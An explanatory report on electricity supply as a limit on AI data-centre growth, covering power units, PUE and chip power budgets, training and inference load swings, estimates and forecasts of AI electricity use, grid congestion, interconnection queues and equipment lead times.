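# Energy supply, thorium reactors and electrification as limits on the growth of computing

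## How does electricity become computing, and how much does AI use today?

A data centre is one or more buildings that house computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The data centres that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models have grown so fast that the largest now need about as much electricity as a big nuclear reactor produces. New power lines and power plants often take longer to build than the data centres they would serve, so many people in the industry expect electricity supply to limit how fast computing can grow. Companies have responded by putting gas plants next to their data centres and signing contracts for nuclear power. Advocates of thorium, a metal that can replace some of the uranium in reactor fuel, see data centres as a market for it. Electric cars, heat pumps and factories switching from fossil fuels to electricity also draw on the same grids.

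How serious the limit is depends first on quantities, and it is easy to mix up two of them.

### Power, energy and averages

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used, so energy is power multiplied by time. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt (GW), or a thousand megawatts (MW), of power. A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt running all year delivers 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Dividing annual energy use in TWh by 8.76 gives average power in GW, so data centres that use 192 TWh in a year draw about 22 GW on average.

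American data centres drew an average of 22 GW in 2024, according to the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). But the grid also has to meet peak load, and data centres request connections large enough for their peak plus a safety margin. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use around 50% of that connection capacity on average, though they warn that the number is poorly documented. At 50%, 22 GW of average load needs about 44 GW of grid connections, and headlines often don't specify whether they are reporting load or connection capacity.

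Power plants also produce less than they could. A plant's capacity factor is the energy it delivers in a year divided by what it would deliver at full output all year. A 1 GW reactor that delivers 7.9 TWh in a year has a capacity factor of 90%, which is typical of American reactors. A solar farm's is roughly 25%, because of night and cloud. Reactors and gas plants supply firm power, which is available at any hour and in any weather. Wind and solar are variable, so a load that runs continuously also needs storage or other plants.

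A data centre's IT power is what its computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole site's power divided by its IT power, so at a PUE of 1.4, every 100 MW of computing adds 40 MW of overhead. Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of 1.45 for all American data centres in 2024, but only 1.145 for those serving AI equipment. Both figures are annual averages. PUE is higher on hot afternoons, and the site's grid connection must be large enough for those conditions.

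### From the grid to the chip

Electricity arrives at a large site at high voltage, and transformers step it down. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps at a 150 MW site where Meta runs 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. The site has five buildings with four halls each, and three main switchboards feed each hall. Each main switchboard carries around 3 MW, of which the planners set aside 2.7 MW for computing and 0.3 MW for cooling and other machinery. Smaller switchboards split the supply among panels rated at up to 197.5 kilowatts (kW), which feed the racks, cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. Power supplies in the racks convert alternating current to direct current, and converters close to the chip lower the voltage to roughly one volt. Batteries along the way supply power during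 short interruptions.

Each switchboard and panel has its own limit, so one part of a site can run out of power while another has some to spare.

Every conversion of voltage or current loses some electricity as heat. The chip does no mechanical work, so nearly all the electricity that reaches it also turns into heat, and the site must use more electricity to remove it. Ostrovsky (2026) explains in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that in modern AI data centres, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates that absorb heat from the servers. The coolant passes the heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. Cooling equipment works hardest in summer, and at Meta's site it sometimes briefly drew more power than the planners had allowed for.

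Graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that do most of AI's arithmetic, use only about 40% of an AI data center's power, even when the site is at peak operation. Luke Emberson and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, calculated this share in *GPUs account for about 40% of power usage in AI data centers* (2025).

### An example with 100,000 chips

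Emberson and Cottier's estimate is a chain of three multipliers, and the same chain gives a rough power requirement for a cluster of any size. The GB200 has a rated power of up to 1,200 watts per processor. For 100,000 of them the sum goes like this (shares rounded):

| Equipment | Multiplier | Running total | Share of the site's power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processors | | 120 MW | 41% |
| Rest of the servers (ordinary processors, links between chips, storage) | × 1.53 | 184 MW | 22% |
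| Other IT equipment (network switches, management computers) | × 1.14 | 209 MW | 9% |
| Cooling, electrical losses, lighting | × 1.4 | 293 MW | 29% |

The first two multipliers come from Nvidia's specifications and reference design, and the third is the average of two industry figures for PUE. The cluster would use about 2.6 TWh in a year at full power. A 1 GW reactor at full output could supply about 340,000 such chips. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), so the cluster needs a little over a third as much power as the city.

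Meta's site provides a rough check on the 2.1 kW per processor implied by the table. The site's 150 MW is probably IT power, because its 60 main switchboards, at 2.5 MW of computing load each (Meta's older planning figure), add up to exactly that. Divided among 83,000 processors, it comes to 1.8 kW each. Part of the difference is probably deliberate, because a lower power limit on each chip lets an operator run more chips on a fixed supply. Ardestani and colleagues calculated that the whole cluster does the most work when the limit is about 80% of the maximum. For an operator who plans this way, 293 MW is somewhat high.

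Some estimates of the processors' share are higher. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives 50% to 60% of the energy in "hyperscale" data centres, the very large sites of companies such as Google and Amazon. Cooling may explain much of the difference. With Berkeley's yearly average PUE of 1.145 instead of the peak value of 1.4, Epoch's calculation also gives 50%.

### Training, inference and load swings

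In training, processors build a model by working through enormous amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers as they go. Inference means running the finished model for users. The same chips can do both, but they draw power in a different pattern for each.

A training job keeps its chips busy around the clock. Demand for inference varies with user activity, so operators have to install enough servers for the busiest hour. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers work at 80% of their computing capability, averaged over a year, and that inference servers reach only 20% by 2030. An idle server still draws 20% of its rated power, according to measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, though some industry experts suspect the figure is 50% in commercial service, where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. Using the Brookhaven figure and assuming, for simplicity,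 that a busy server draws its full rated power, a training server would average 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 84% of its rating, and an inference server 36%. The utilisation figures are the weakest part of this estimate because they rest on conversations with industry and hardly any measurement.

Inference probably uses more electricity in total. Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024, and that its share is falling. A single final training run is a small part of the whole: Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites 0.31 TWh for xAI's Grok 4, about 0.2% of what AI used in 2025. (Companies spend many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run, Ostrovsky notes.)

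Training is harder for the grid to handle, though, because the chips work in step. Each computes its part of a batch, waits while they all exchange results, and starts again. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes power swinging between peak and idle within milliseconds during these exchanges, and when a job starts, stops or saves its progress. Inference may involve smaller groups of synchronised servers and so cause smaller fluctuations, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

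A chip can change its power within microseconds, but its power supply holds the incoming current steady for a cycle or two, so a whole site takes roughly 50 milliseconds to ramp, as *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) explains. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) gives ramps of tens to hundreds of megawatts per second, which is far faster than grid operators allow. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports limits of 10 MW per minute in Alberta and up to 60 MW per minute in Denmark. Under Alberta's limit, a 100 MW increase would have to take at least ten minutes rather than one second.

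Repeated power swings are a separate concern because they can match a frequency at which generators on the grid naturally oscillate against one another. Much of the research on this uses simulations, but there are some measurements. Dominion, a utility in Virginia, found an oscillation of about 0.4 cycles per second in a year of grid recordings, which engineers at first mistook for a stability problem. Dominion also recorded a much faster oscillation that lasted about two hours. The site's owner confirmed that backup power units caused the faster one, so training does not cause every disturbance near a data centre. Batteries can absorb the swings before they reach the grid, and Jensen and colleagues have built a 10 kW prototype rack that does this.

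### How much AI draws now

Data center operators know how much electricity their own sites use but publish little of that data, so researchers estimate AI's total use in two main ways.

One way to estimate AI's power use is to count chips. In January 2026, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and colleagues at Epoch AI multiplied the number of AI chips sold by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to account for everything else in the building, and got about 30 GW for the end of 2025. Electricity demand peaks at around 31 GW in New York State and 19 GW in the Netherlands. The 30 GW figure assumes that every chip was running at full power at the same time, but some may not have been installed yet. Most of the sales estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could also be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

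AI's electricity use can also be estimated from the energy consumed over a year. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year. Our World in Data, using IEA figures, reports that AI-focused sites used 155 TWh of that, an average of about 18 GW. Some of the gap between this average and Epoch's 30 GW is expected, because the stock of chips grew throughout 2025 and chips rarely run at their full rated power.

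Joule Post's *How Much Energy Does an AI Data Center Use?* (2026) reports that the market-research firm Gartner expects all data centres to use 565 TWh of electricity in 2026. Gartner expects the AI servers' share to rise from 95 TWh in 2025 to 175 TWh in 2026, an average of 20 GW. Ostrovsky gives a less precise figure of "tens of gigawatts" for mid-2026.

All data centres together used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, and the AI-focused ones used 0.5%. In the United States, data centres used 4.7% of electricity in 2024. In Smith and colleagues' model, their use grows another 22% in 2025, to about 234 TWh. Our World in Data estimates that AI uses around 2% of American electricity. Data centres are also concentrated in certain places, and they use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's.

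All these shares come from models. Smith and colleagues multiply shipments of servers and chips by an assumed average power for each type, and then by PUE. Totals vary with the modelling choices. S&P Global's estimate for the world in 2025 is about 60% above the IEA's, and cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out, may account for almost two-thirds of the difference.

The largest operating site in Epoch's November 2026 ranking is New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic and which has about 1,037 MW of IT power. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. Epoch bases these figures on permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment, and estimates that about 80% of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so first place is far from certain. The ranking also depends on the measure.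 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity. Epoch's usual PUE values, 1.2 for companies like Amazon and 1.4 for most others, would also put Colossus 2 ahead in total power, with about 1.32 GW to New Carlisle's 1.24 GW. At full load, either site would need more than the whole output of a typical large reactor. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

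## How much electricity is computing expected to need, and how good have such forecasts been?

The record for power demand at a single site has recently doubled every ten months. At that pace it would reach nearly 30 GW by late 2030, more than all American data centres drew on average in 2024. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an independent American research organisation, says sites "cannot keep doubling in size forever". Nobody knows when they will stop. Forecasters have three main methods. They can extend the growth of the computing used for training, add up the chips that manufacturers expect to ship, or count the data centres that developers have announced.

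### Extending the trend in training

Training compute is the number of calculations it takes to train a model. EPRI found that for the largest models it has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Power grows more slowly, because newer hardware does more calculations per watt and because developers let training runs go on for longer:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

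EPRI assumes that efficiency will improve by 33% to 52% a year and that runs will lengthen by 10% to 20% a year. The power of the largest run then grows 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10), or 2.9-fold, a year with the smaller gains and 2.3-fold a year with the larger ones. After five years, the largest run would draw three times as much power with the smaller gains as with the larger ones. Epoch AI concludes that the largest runs in 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 GW each, up from 100 to 150 MW in 2025.

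EPRI judges that training runs, which had been lengthening by 25% to 50% a year, will lengthen more slowly because they already last more than 100 days. Its forecast leaves out limits on the supply of power. EPRI also notes that a single training cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if the trend holds.

The trend may not be holding. xAI's Grok 3 took about 4 × 10²⁶ calculations in February 2025, so the trend would put a leading model of mid-2026 at around 3 × 10²⁷. Ostrovsky, writing in July 2026, gives about 10²⁶ for recent frontier models. That figure is weak evidence because it is a round number for general readers, but it is only about a thirtieth of the trend value.

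The largest training run is also a poor guide to AI's total power demand, which includes inference. EPRI estimated the total from the computing capacity of all installed Nvidia chips, which was growing 2.3-fold a year. Dividing by a 1.4-fold annual gain in efficiency gives growth in electricity demand of 64% a year. At that rate, demand would rise from 10 GW worldwide in 2025 to about 120 GW in 2030, and EPRI assumes that half of it will be in the United States. Forecasts based on spending vary more. EPRI gets 50 GW for the United States if the big technology companies keep raising their investment by 40% a year, but 30 GW if they raise it by the 5% a year that Bloomberg Intelligence expects.

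A forecast depends on its starting point as much as its growth rate. Epoch AI's later count of chips came to 30 GW for the end of 2025, three times EPRI's figure for earlier that year. Growth of 64% a year from 30 GW gives 217 GW by the end of 2029, and half of that is 108 GW. Ostrovsky's figure for American AI data centres at the end of the decade is 100 GW, twice EPRI's "more than 50". The higher starting point alone is enough to explain the difference.

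### Adding up shipments

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the IEA start with the industry's projections of server and chip shipments and convert them to electricity use. The resulting estimates are harder to inflate than a list of announcements, because few companies buy expensive chips and leave them unused.

It still depends on how hard the machines work. Smith and colleagues put American data centre use in 2030 at 649 TWh in their reference case, then changed one assumption at a time:

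| Change | Use in 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer installations of equipment | 578 TWh |
| Shorter working life for AI chips | 590 TWh |
| More graphics chips shipped | 664 TWh |
| AI servers busier, and using more power when idle | 782 TWh |

The last change, to the poorly measured utilisation figures, affects the result most. Combining the uncertainties gives a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

A shipment forecast can also be too high if buyers can't get power for the chips they order, or too low if it covers only AI chips. In *AI data center energy in 2026*, David Mytton points out that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) also need many ordinary processors, memory, storage and networking.

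### Counting projects and grid requests

EPRI used the third method in its 2026 scenarios. Its *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) explains that the low case includes most of the projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The high case includes all the projects in both groups, plus 30% of those in early planning. Demand in 2030 is 380 TWh in the low case and 790 TWh in the high case. Most of that gap comes from different guesses about how many announced projects developers will finish.

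Requests for grid connections are even less reliable. Developers sometimes apply to several utilities for the same data centre and then drop the slower or more expensive applications, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). Utilities use these applications in their forecasts, so one data centre can raise several utilities' forecasts. When AEP Ohio imposed extra requirements on applicants in 2025, its queue shrank by more than half, from 30 GW to 13 GW, though some of the missing 17 GW may have been real projects whose owners rejected the new terms.

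*Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Amory Lovins, 2025) reports that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had received requests for 99 GW of new load by February 2025, up from 41 GW a year earlier. The record peak for the whole Texas grid was 85.5 GW. Data centres accounted for 41 GW of the 99 GW requested. Even a data centre that gets built takes several years to fill up, and EPRI notes that its peak demand is typically well below the capacity its owner announced.

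Project counts can also be too low, because they leave out data centres that nobody has announced. EPRI's 2026 projections are about 60% higher than its 2024 ones, mainly because of new projects. In 2026, the research firm BloombergNEF raised its forecast for American data centres in 2030 to 118 GW, 52% more than it had forecast the previous December. Utility Dive reports that the firm had also underestimated the capacity installed in 2025.

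### The forecasts in common units

Published figures in gigawatts are hard to compare because some describe average power and others capacity. A slide from EPRI (2026) gives 45 to 94 GW for EPRI's own scenarios, which is close to average power. The EPRI paper of 2025 lists Berkeley's forecast for 2028 as 74 to 132 GW of capacity, which is double the average power. Smith warns in the talk *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that the capacity figures common in the industry may not be convertible into consumption.

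*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, shows how easily errors arise when converting capacity into annual electricity use. It projects that over 80 GW of data centres could come online by 2030 and use over 800 TWh a year, but 80 GW running continuously would use only 701 TWh. Both figures can be right only if the 80 GW counts just IT power, excluding cooling and other overhead, or if the actual capacity is well above 80 GW.

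The table below converts the main forecasts to average power. For the two forecasts of AI capacity, the conversion is based on EPRI's assumption, used in estimating AI's current load, that data centres use 70% of capacity on average. The 2028 range comes from *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), and Mytton lists it alongside the IEA's figure for the United States.

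| Forecast | Covers | Published figure | Average power | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEA, April 2025 | World, all data centres | 945 TWh in 2030 | 108 GW | Server shipments, with supply limits |
| IEA, 2026 | World, all data centres | 950 TWh in 2030 | 108 GW | Tighter bottlenecks before 2030 |
| Shehabi and colleagues, December 2024 | US, all data centres | 325–580 TWh in 2028 | 37–66 GW | Equipment shipments |
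| IEA, April 2025 | US, all data centres | 426 TWh in 2030 | 49 GW | Same as its world forecast |
| EPRI, February 2026 | US, all data centres | 380–790 TWh in 2030 | 43–90 GW | Share of projects completed |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | US, all data centres | 521–843 TWh in 2030 | 59–96 GW | Equipment shipments |
| EPRI with Epoch AI, August 2025 | US, AI only | Over 50 GW in 2030 | About 35 GW | 60–70% growth a year from 5 GW |
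| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | US, AI only | 100 GW by 2030 | About 70 GW | Recent trend continues |

Later forecasts for the United States are mostly higher. Ostrovsky's figure for AI alone is nearly as large as Smith and colleagues' reference case of 74 GW for all American data centres. Neither Ostrovsky nor EPRI's 2025 paper subtracts anything for power that is not delivered.

The IEA and Berkeley projections are inconsistent. By their figures, American data centres used about 234 of the world's 485 TWh in 2025, which leaves 251 TWh for all other countries. In 2030 they would use 649 of 950 TWh, leaving 301. The rest of the world would then add only 50 TWh in five years, yet the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects that China alone will add around 175 TWh between 2024 and 2030. Either the IEA's world total is too low or Berkeley's American one is too high. The IEA's total implies that growth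 will slow from 17% in 2025 to about 14% a year, while Berkeley's reference case implies growth of about 23% a year in the United States. The IEA has cited bottlenecks in chips, equipment and grid connections as a reason to discount faster growth before 2030. If those bottlenecks ease sooner than it expects, its figure will be too low.

Some forecasts lie well outside this range. The Information cites projections of more than 300 GW by 2030 from the research institute RAND and others. AI's power would have to double every year from EPRI's 10 GW in 2025 to reach that level. At the low end, *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) projects 239 to 295 TWh for six large technology companies in 2030. The paper assumes that the companies will expand their sites by 15%, 25% or 35% a year, so its result is largely a restatement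 of that assumption.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, forecasters in the Pacific Northwest assumed that electricity demand would keep growing at 7% a year, as it had for two decades. The Washington Public Power Supply System began building five reactors. The energy shocks of the mid-1970s broke the trend, and the utility finished only one. In July 1983 it announced that it couldn't pay $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest public bond failure in American history. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that some customers still pay for the unfinished reactors in their monthly bills.

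In 1999, the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020, and argued that the economy therefore needed many more coal plants. Lovins writes that top officials believed such claims and that investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded power plants. Data centres used 1.9% of American electricity in 2018, according to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026), and 4.4% in 2023, according to Berkeley Lab. Information technology also includes home and office computers, so the comparison isn't exact, but the claim was too high by roughly a factor of ten.

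In the 2010s, data centres' electricity use grew far more slowly than the services they supported. Companies moved work from their own half-idle server rooms to large, efficient cloud sites. Virtualisation let one machine do the work of several, and cooling and other overheads took a smaller share of the electricity. American data centres still went from using 58 TWh in 2014 to 76 TWh in 2018, a rise of about 7% a year. People often describe demand in that decade as flat, which is nearly true of total American electricity use but not of data centres.

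Berkeley's researchers, unlike the coal industry, then forecast too little growth. Data Center Dynamics reports that by 2018 actual electricity use was higher than in any scenario in their 2016 report, because they had not foreseen the growth of AI servers. Use grew 18% a year from 2018 to 2023. Forecasts had been too high when made in years of fast growth and too low when made in years of slow growth, so today's, made during very fast growth, may be too high.

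Mytton reviewed 258 estimates of data centre energy published between 2007 and 2021 and found only two reliable sources, one of them Berkeley. Some of the forecasts made since then can already be checked against later estimates:

- **Berkeley, December 2024.** The 2028 range implies growth of 13% to 27% a year from 176 TWh in 2023, which would give 225 to 284 TWh in 2025. Smith and colleagues' later figure is about 234 TWh, near the bottom of the range. A steady path from there to their 649 TWh in 2030 passes through about 430 TWh in 2028, close to the middle of the old forecast.
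- **EPRI, May 2024.** Its highest case had growth of 15% a year, with data centres reaching 9.1% of American electricity in 2030. Growth in 2024 and 2025 averaged 15% on Berkeley's figures. EPRI's lowest case is now 9%.
- **IEA, April 2025.** World use grew 17% in 2025, in line with its projection. That is a forecast less than a year ahead, so it was an easy test.
- **AI's share.** Lovins cited an estimate that AI would use 11% of the world's data centre power in 2025. AI-focused sites used 32%, going by IEA figures, although those sites also do some other work.

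Most of these checks compare one model's results with another's, and the Berkeley check compares results from the same team. Still, the recent errors are mostly underestimates, and all of them are far smaller than the 1999 error.

### Why use rises while tasks get cheaper

The 1999 claim failed partly because computers became much more efficient, and AI's efficiency is improving faster than theirs did. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, through better software as well as better chips. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now.

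Yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. If all of that electricity had gone into one kind of task, and each task had needed a tenth of the energy it needed the year before, the number of tasks would have risen 15-fold. The main AI companies reported only about three times as many active users. This estimate is rough because training takes part of the electricity, but it suggests that each user was getting several times as much computing as a year earlier.

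Chips have improved more slowly than software. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At these rates, the electrical power that each quarter's new chips need is growing about 1.8-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4).

The methods that held down electricity use in the 2010s can now save less. Mytton argues that the move from wasteful server rooms to efficient cloud sites can happen only once, and AI companies began in the efficient sites. At AI equipment's average PUE of 1.145, eliminating all overhead, including cooling, would save less than 13% of the electricity.

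Lower costs can also increase use. If a task takes a tenth as much energy and customers order twenty times as many because the price has fallen, total energy use doubles. Economists call this a rebound effect. Its size for AI depends on how much more work people would hand over at a lower price, which is hard to know in advance.

### The risk of building too much

Lovins warned in May 2025 that the United States was about to repeat the mistake of 1999. He wrote that AI's efficiency was quadrupling roughly every year and that nobody could know how large its market would be. Developers had proposed hundreds of data centres, many of which they would never build. He thought utilities and power companies could waste hundreds of billions of dollars on plants and lines for them, and that households could end up paying. He wanted regulators to make developers guarantee their payments for power with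 bonds or insurance. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article recommends deposits and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which customers pay for the power they promised to use even if they don't use it.

His argument about speculative requests has held up well, as AEP Ohio's queue shows, but his reading of actual demand has not. He wrote that AI's effect on electricity use had "scarcely yet emerged from the noise", and American data centres' electricity use grew by an estimated 22% that same year.

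The main reply to the efficiency argument is that people have moved on to tasks that need more computing. A reasoning model generates long intermediate working before it answers. An agent splits a job into many steps and calls a model for each one, so the amount of computing no longer depends on how many questions a person has time to type. The IEA estimates that tasks like these, and generating video, use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Ostrovsky estimates that a short chatbot exchange takes about 0.6 watt-hours. A task that used a thousand times as much would take 0.6 kWh, and ten of those a day would use a fifth as much electricity as an average American household.

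However, efficiency gains also apply to the heavy tasks, and customers will keep paying for those tasks only if the results are worth the price. Mytton accepts that agents add demand but remains sceptical of the highest forecasts, because companies have a strong incentive to cut their energy costs.

Building too little is also a risk. McKinsey's *Powering AI* argues that a short-term power shortfall is likely and that underbuilding may be the greater near-term danger. Crosier and colleagues explain how doubts about demand can cause a shortage. In their model of the Texas grid, every new power plant lowers the price the owner's other plants receive, so an investor may stop building while demand is still rising. They also cite PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states. PJM raised its demand forecast for 2028–29 by roughly 2 GW, but its July 2026 auction for that period attracted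 only about 525 MW of new resources.

For planning power plants, demand after 2030 matters more than the forecasts in the table, because a large gas plant takes about four years to plan and build, and the most recent American nuclear expansion took nearly two decades. The IEA's 2025 scenarios for world data centre use in 2035 range from about 700 TWh, if AI adoption disappoints and bottlenecks persist, to more than 1,700 TWh, if adoption is strong and the bottlenecks ease. The difference is about 114 GW of average power, or the full output of more than a hundred large reactors.

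## What delays electricity for a new data centre?

A new data centre may have to wait for power because fuel is short, there are too few power plants, the lines and transformers that would carry power to the site are too small, or the site lacks permission to connect. These problems have different remedies and cause delays of different lengths, though people tend to call them all a power shortage.

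Fuel is the smallest problem in the United States. CSIS wrote in 2025 that gas production was booming, with prices near all-time lows, and called access to fuel a "nonissue". However, pipelines restrict where gas plants can be built, and gas can run short during winter storms. CSIS notes that the grid operator PJM therefore counts on gas plants for only 78% of their rated output.

### Power plants and the peak

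Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres and that the only problem is delivering it, but CSIS argues that the country has effectively no spare capacity. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mostly about energy over a whole year and the second is about power in the hours when supply is tightest.

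The rated capacity of American power plants grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2025, to 1,318 GW. Much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which may produce little when demand peaks, so grid operators count only part of it as dependable. PJM, one of these operators, counts 95% of nuclear capacity, 84% of coal, 34% of onshore wind and 13% of solar. At those percentages, replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar. CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country and found that dependable capacity had not grown since 2010 and might have shrunk. The calculation is rough because each grid has its own percentages.

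That did little harm while demand was flat. But PJM expected its peak demand to rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW of the increase, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). (FERC is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates transmission between states.) PJM has since lowered its 2030 forecast by just under 1 GW. Works in Progress reports that in 2025 PJM couldn't buy enough future capacity to cover its projected demand, and that the Texas operator, ERCOT, expects to fall short in summer 2028. New plants must also replace retiring ones before they can supply new customers, so keeping a coal plant open longer indirectly helps data centres.

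### Why a grid with spare energy can refuse a new user

Suppose an area's power plants can produce 400 MW, and the lines into it can safely carry another 1,000 MW. Local demand averages 800 MW but reaches 1,350 MW on the hottest afternoon. A company wants to add a data centre that draws a steady 200 MW.

Over the year there is plenty of room. The area could get 600 MW more than it uses on average, which is three times what the data centre needs. On the hottest afternoon, though, total demand would be 1,550 MW, and the plants and lines can supply only 1,400 MW. The utility would have to cut somebody off, so it makes the data centre wait for a bigger line or a new local plant. If demand is above 1,200 MW for only 100 hours a year without the data centre, then the company is waiting for equipment that it needs about 1% of the time. (A data centre that could reduce its load in those hours might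 not have to wait.)

Building a power plant outside the area would not help, because the lines into the area are already full at the peak, which engineers call congestion. Congestion also raises costs when nobody loses power, because the operator has to run expensive plants near the users while cheaper ones beyond the full line sit idle. Works in Progress puts the cost of congestion and similar inefficiencies in the United States at $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before. It also reports that 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time in 2024.

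### The queue for power plants

Power plants and large users both need studies before they connect, but they usually go through separate processes. The one for power plants is more uniform. At most American grid operators it goes roughly like this:

1. The developer files a request, pays a deposit and, on many grids, proves that it has land to build on.
2. The operator adds the plant to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and looks for lines and transformers that would overload. This is the system impact study.
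3. The operator estimates the cost of upgrading them, and the developer decides whether to go on. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.
4. The operator works out the physical connection and gives the developer another quote. If the developer accepts, they sign an interconnection agreement.
5. The utility builds the upgrades, and the plant connects.

For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to signature was 34 months. The whole process took a median of 55 months that year, up from less than 20 months in 2005. A survey of developers found that building transmission was the most common cause of delay, so the studies cause only part of it.

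Withdrawals make the wait longer for other projects. Once a study shows that a project needs an upgrade, the operator assumes in later studies that the upgrade will exist. If the project drops out and nobody builds the upgrade, those later studies may be wrong and the operator may have to redo them. In one extreme case that Works in Progress describes, a restudy raised a 242 MW wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was running.

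Operators now study projects in groups, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose three plants contribute equally to the need for a $90 million upgrade, so each owes $30 million. If one withdraws and the other two still need the whole upgrade, they owe $45 million each. A second plant may then withdraw too, leaving the last to pay the full $90 million.

Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have filed since 2000. Some were speculative or duplicate requests, like many applications for data centres. As the process gets slower and its costs get harder to predict, developers have more reason to file extra requests, which slows the process further.

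### The queue for large users

A data centre in PJM's area applies to its local utility instead. PJM "does not have a load interconnection queue" (PJM, 2026). Each utility has its own procedures for studying the new load and planning any local upgrades. PJM then checks that the local plans won't harm the wider grid, and uses the utilities' lists of expected large users in its demand forecast. In September 2026, 12 utilities submitted these lists.

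The two processes also divide costs differently. A power plant's developer pays for all the grid upgrades its project requires. When a utility plans a local upgrade for a data centre, PJM's rules assign the cost to the utility's whole zone, so other customers may pay part of it.

Waiting times for large users are harder to establish because their applications are spread over many utilities. CSIS reported in 2025 that data centres in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market for them, faced waits of up to seven years. That figure is a maximum for an unusually crowded place, so it isn't comparable with the 55-month median for power plants. PJM currently projects that its own studies of generation and of transmission service for large users will take about two years, not including construction.

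Speculation is at least as bad in this queue. Works in Progress reports that data centres seeking to connect to ERCOT's grid added up to 143.5 GW in October 2025. *Half of US data center pipeline is stalled* (Raman, 2026) reports that ERCOT had about 474 GW of requests by August 2026, roughly 90% of them from data centres. That would be about 427 GW in Texas, more than three times BloombergNEF's forecast for the whole country in 2030.

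Grid operators also need to study large users for reasons unrelated to peak demand. On 22 July 2026, data centres drawing nearly 3.9 GW switched from the grid to their own generators after a routine disturbance on a transmission line. PJM (2026) calls it the largest such transfer in its history and says it affected voltage and frequency across the eastern United States. PJM managed it safely, but has since proposed rules on how large a disturbance a data centre must tolerate before disconnecting.

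### Turbines, transformers and circuit breakers

Developers who have permission can still be delayed if they can't get the equipment. The best-known figures for transformers come from a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reported in POWER Magazine. The law firm Foley & Lardner was still citing the survey in September 2026. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* gives the earlier level. Figures for circuit breakers and switchgear (the assemblies of breakers, fuses and switches that protect a site) are less reliable because they come from two market research vendors, in Virtue Market Research's *Transmission & Substation Equipment Lead Times* and Enki AI's *Grid Component Shortages*. The turbine date is from Jaffe (2026), who covers the energy industry.

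| Equipment | Earlier wait | Latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gas turbines from GE Vernova | Past 2028, for orders in 2025 | Delivery in 2031, for orders in mid-2026 |
| Power transformers | About 50 weeks in 2021 | 128 weeks in mid-2025 |
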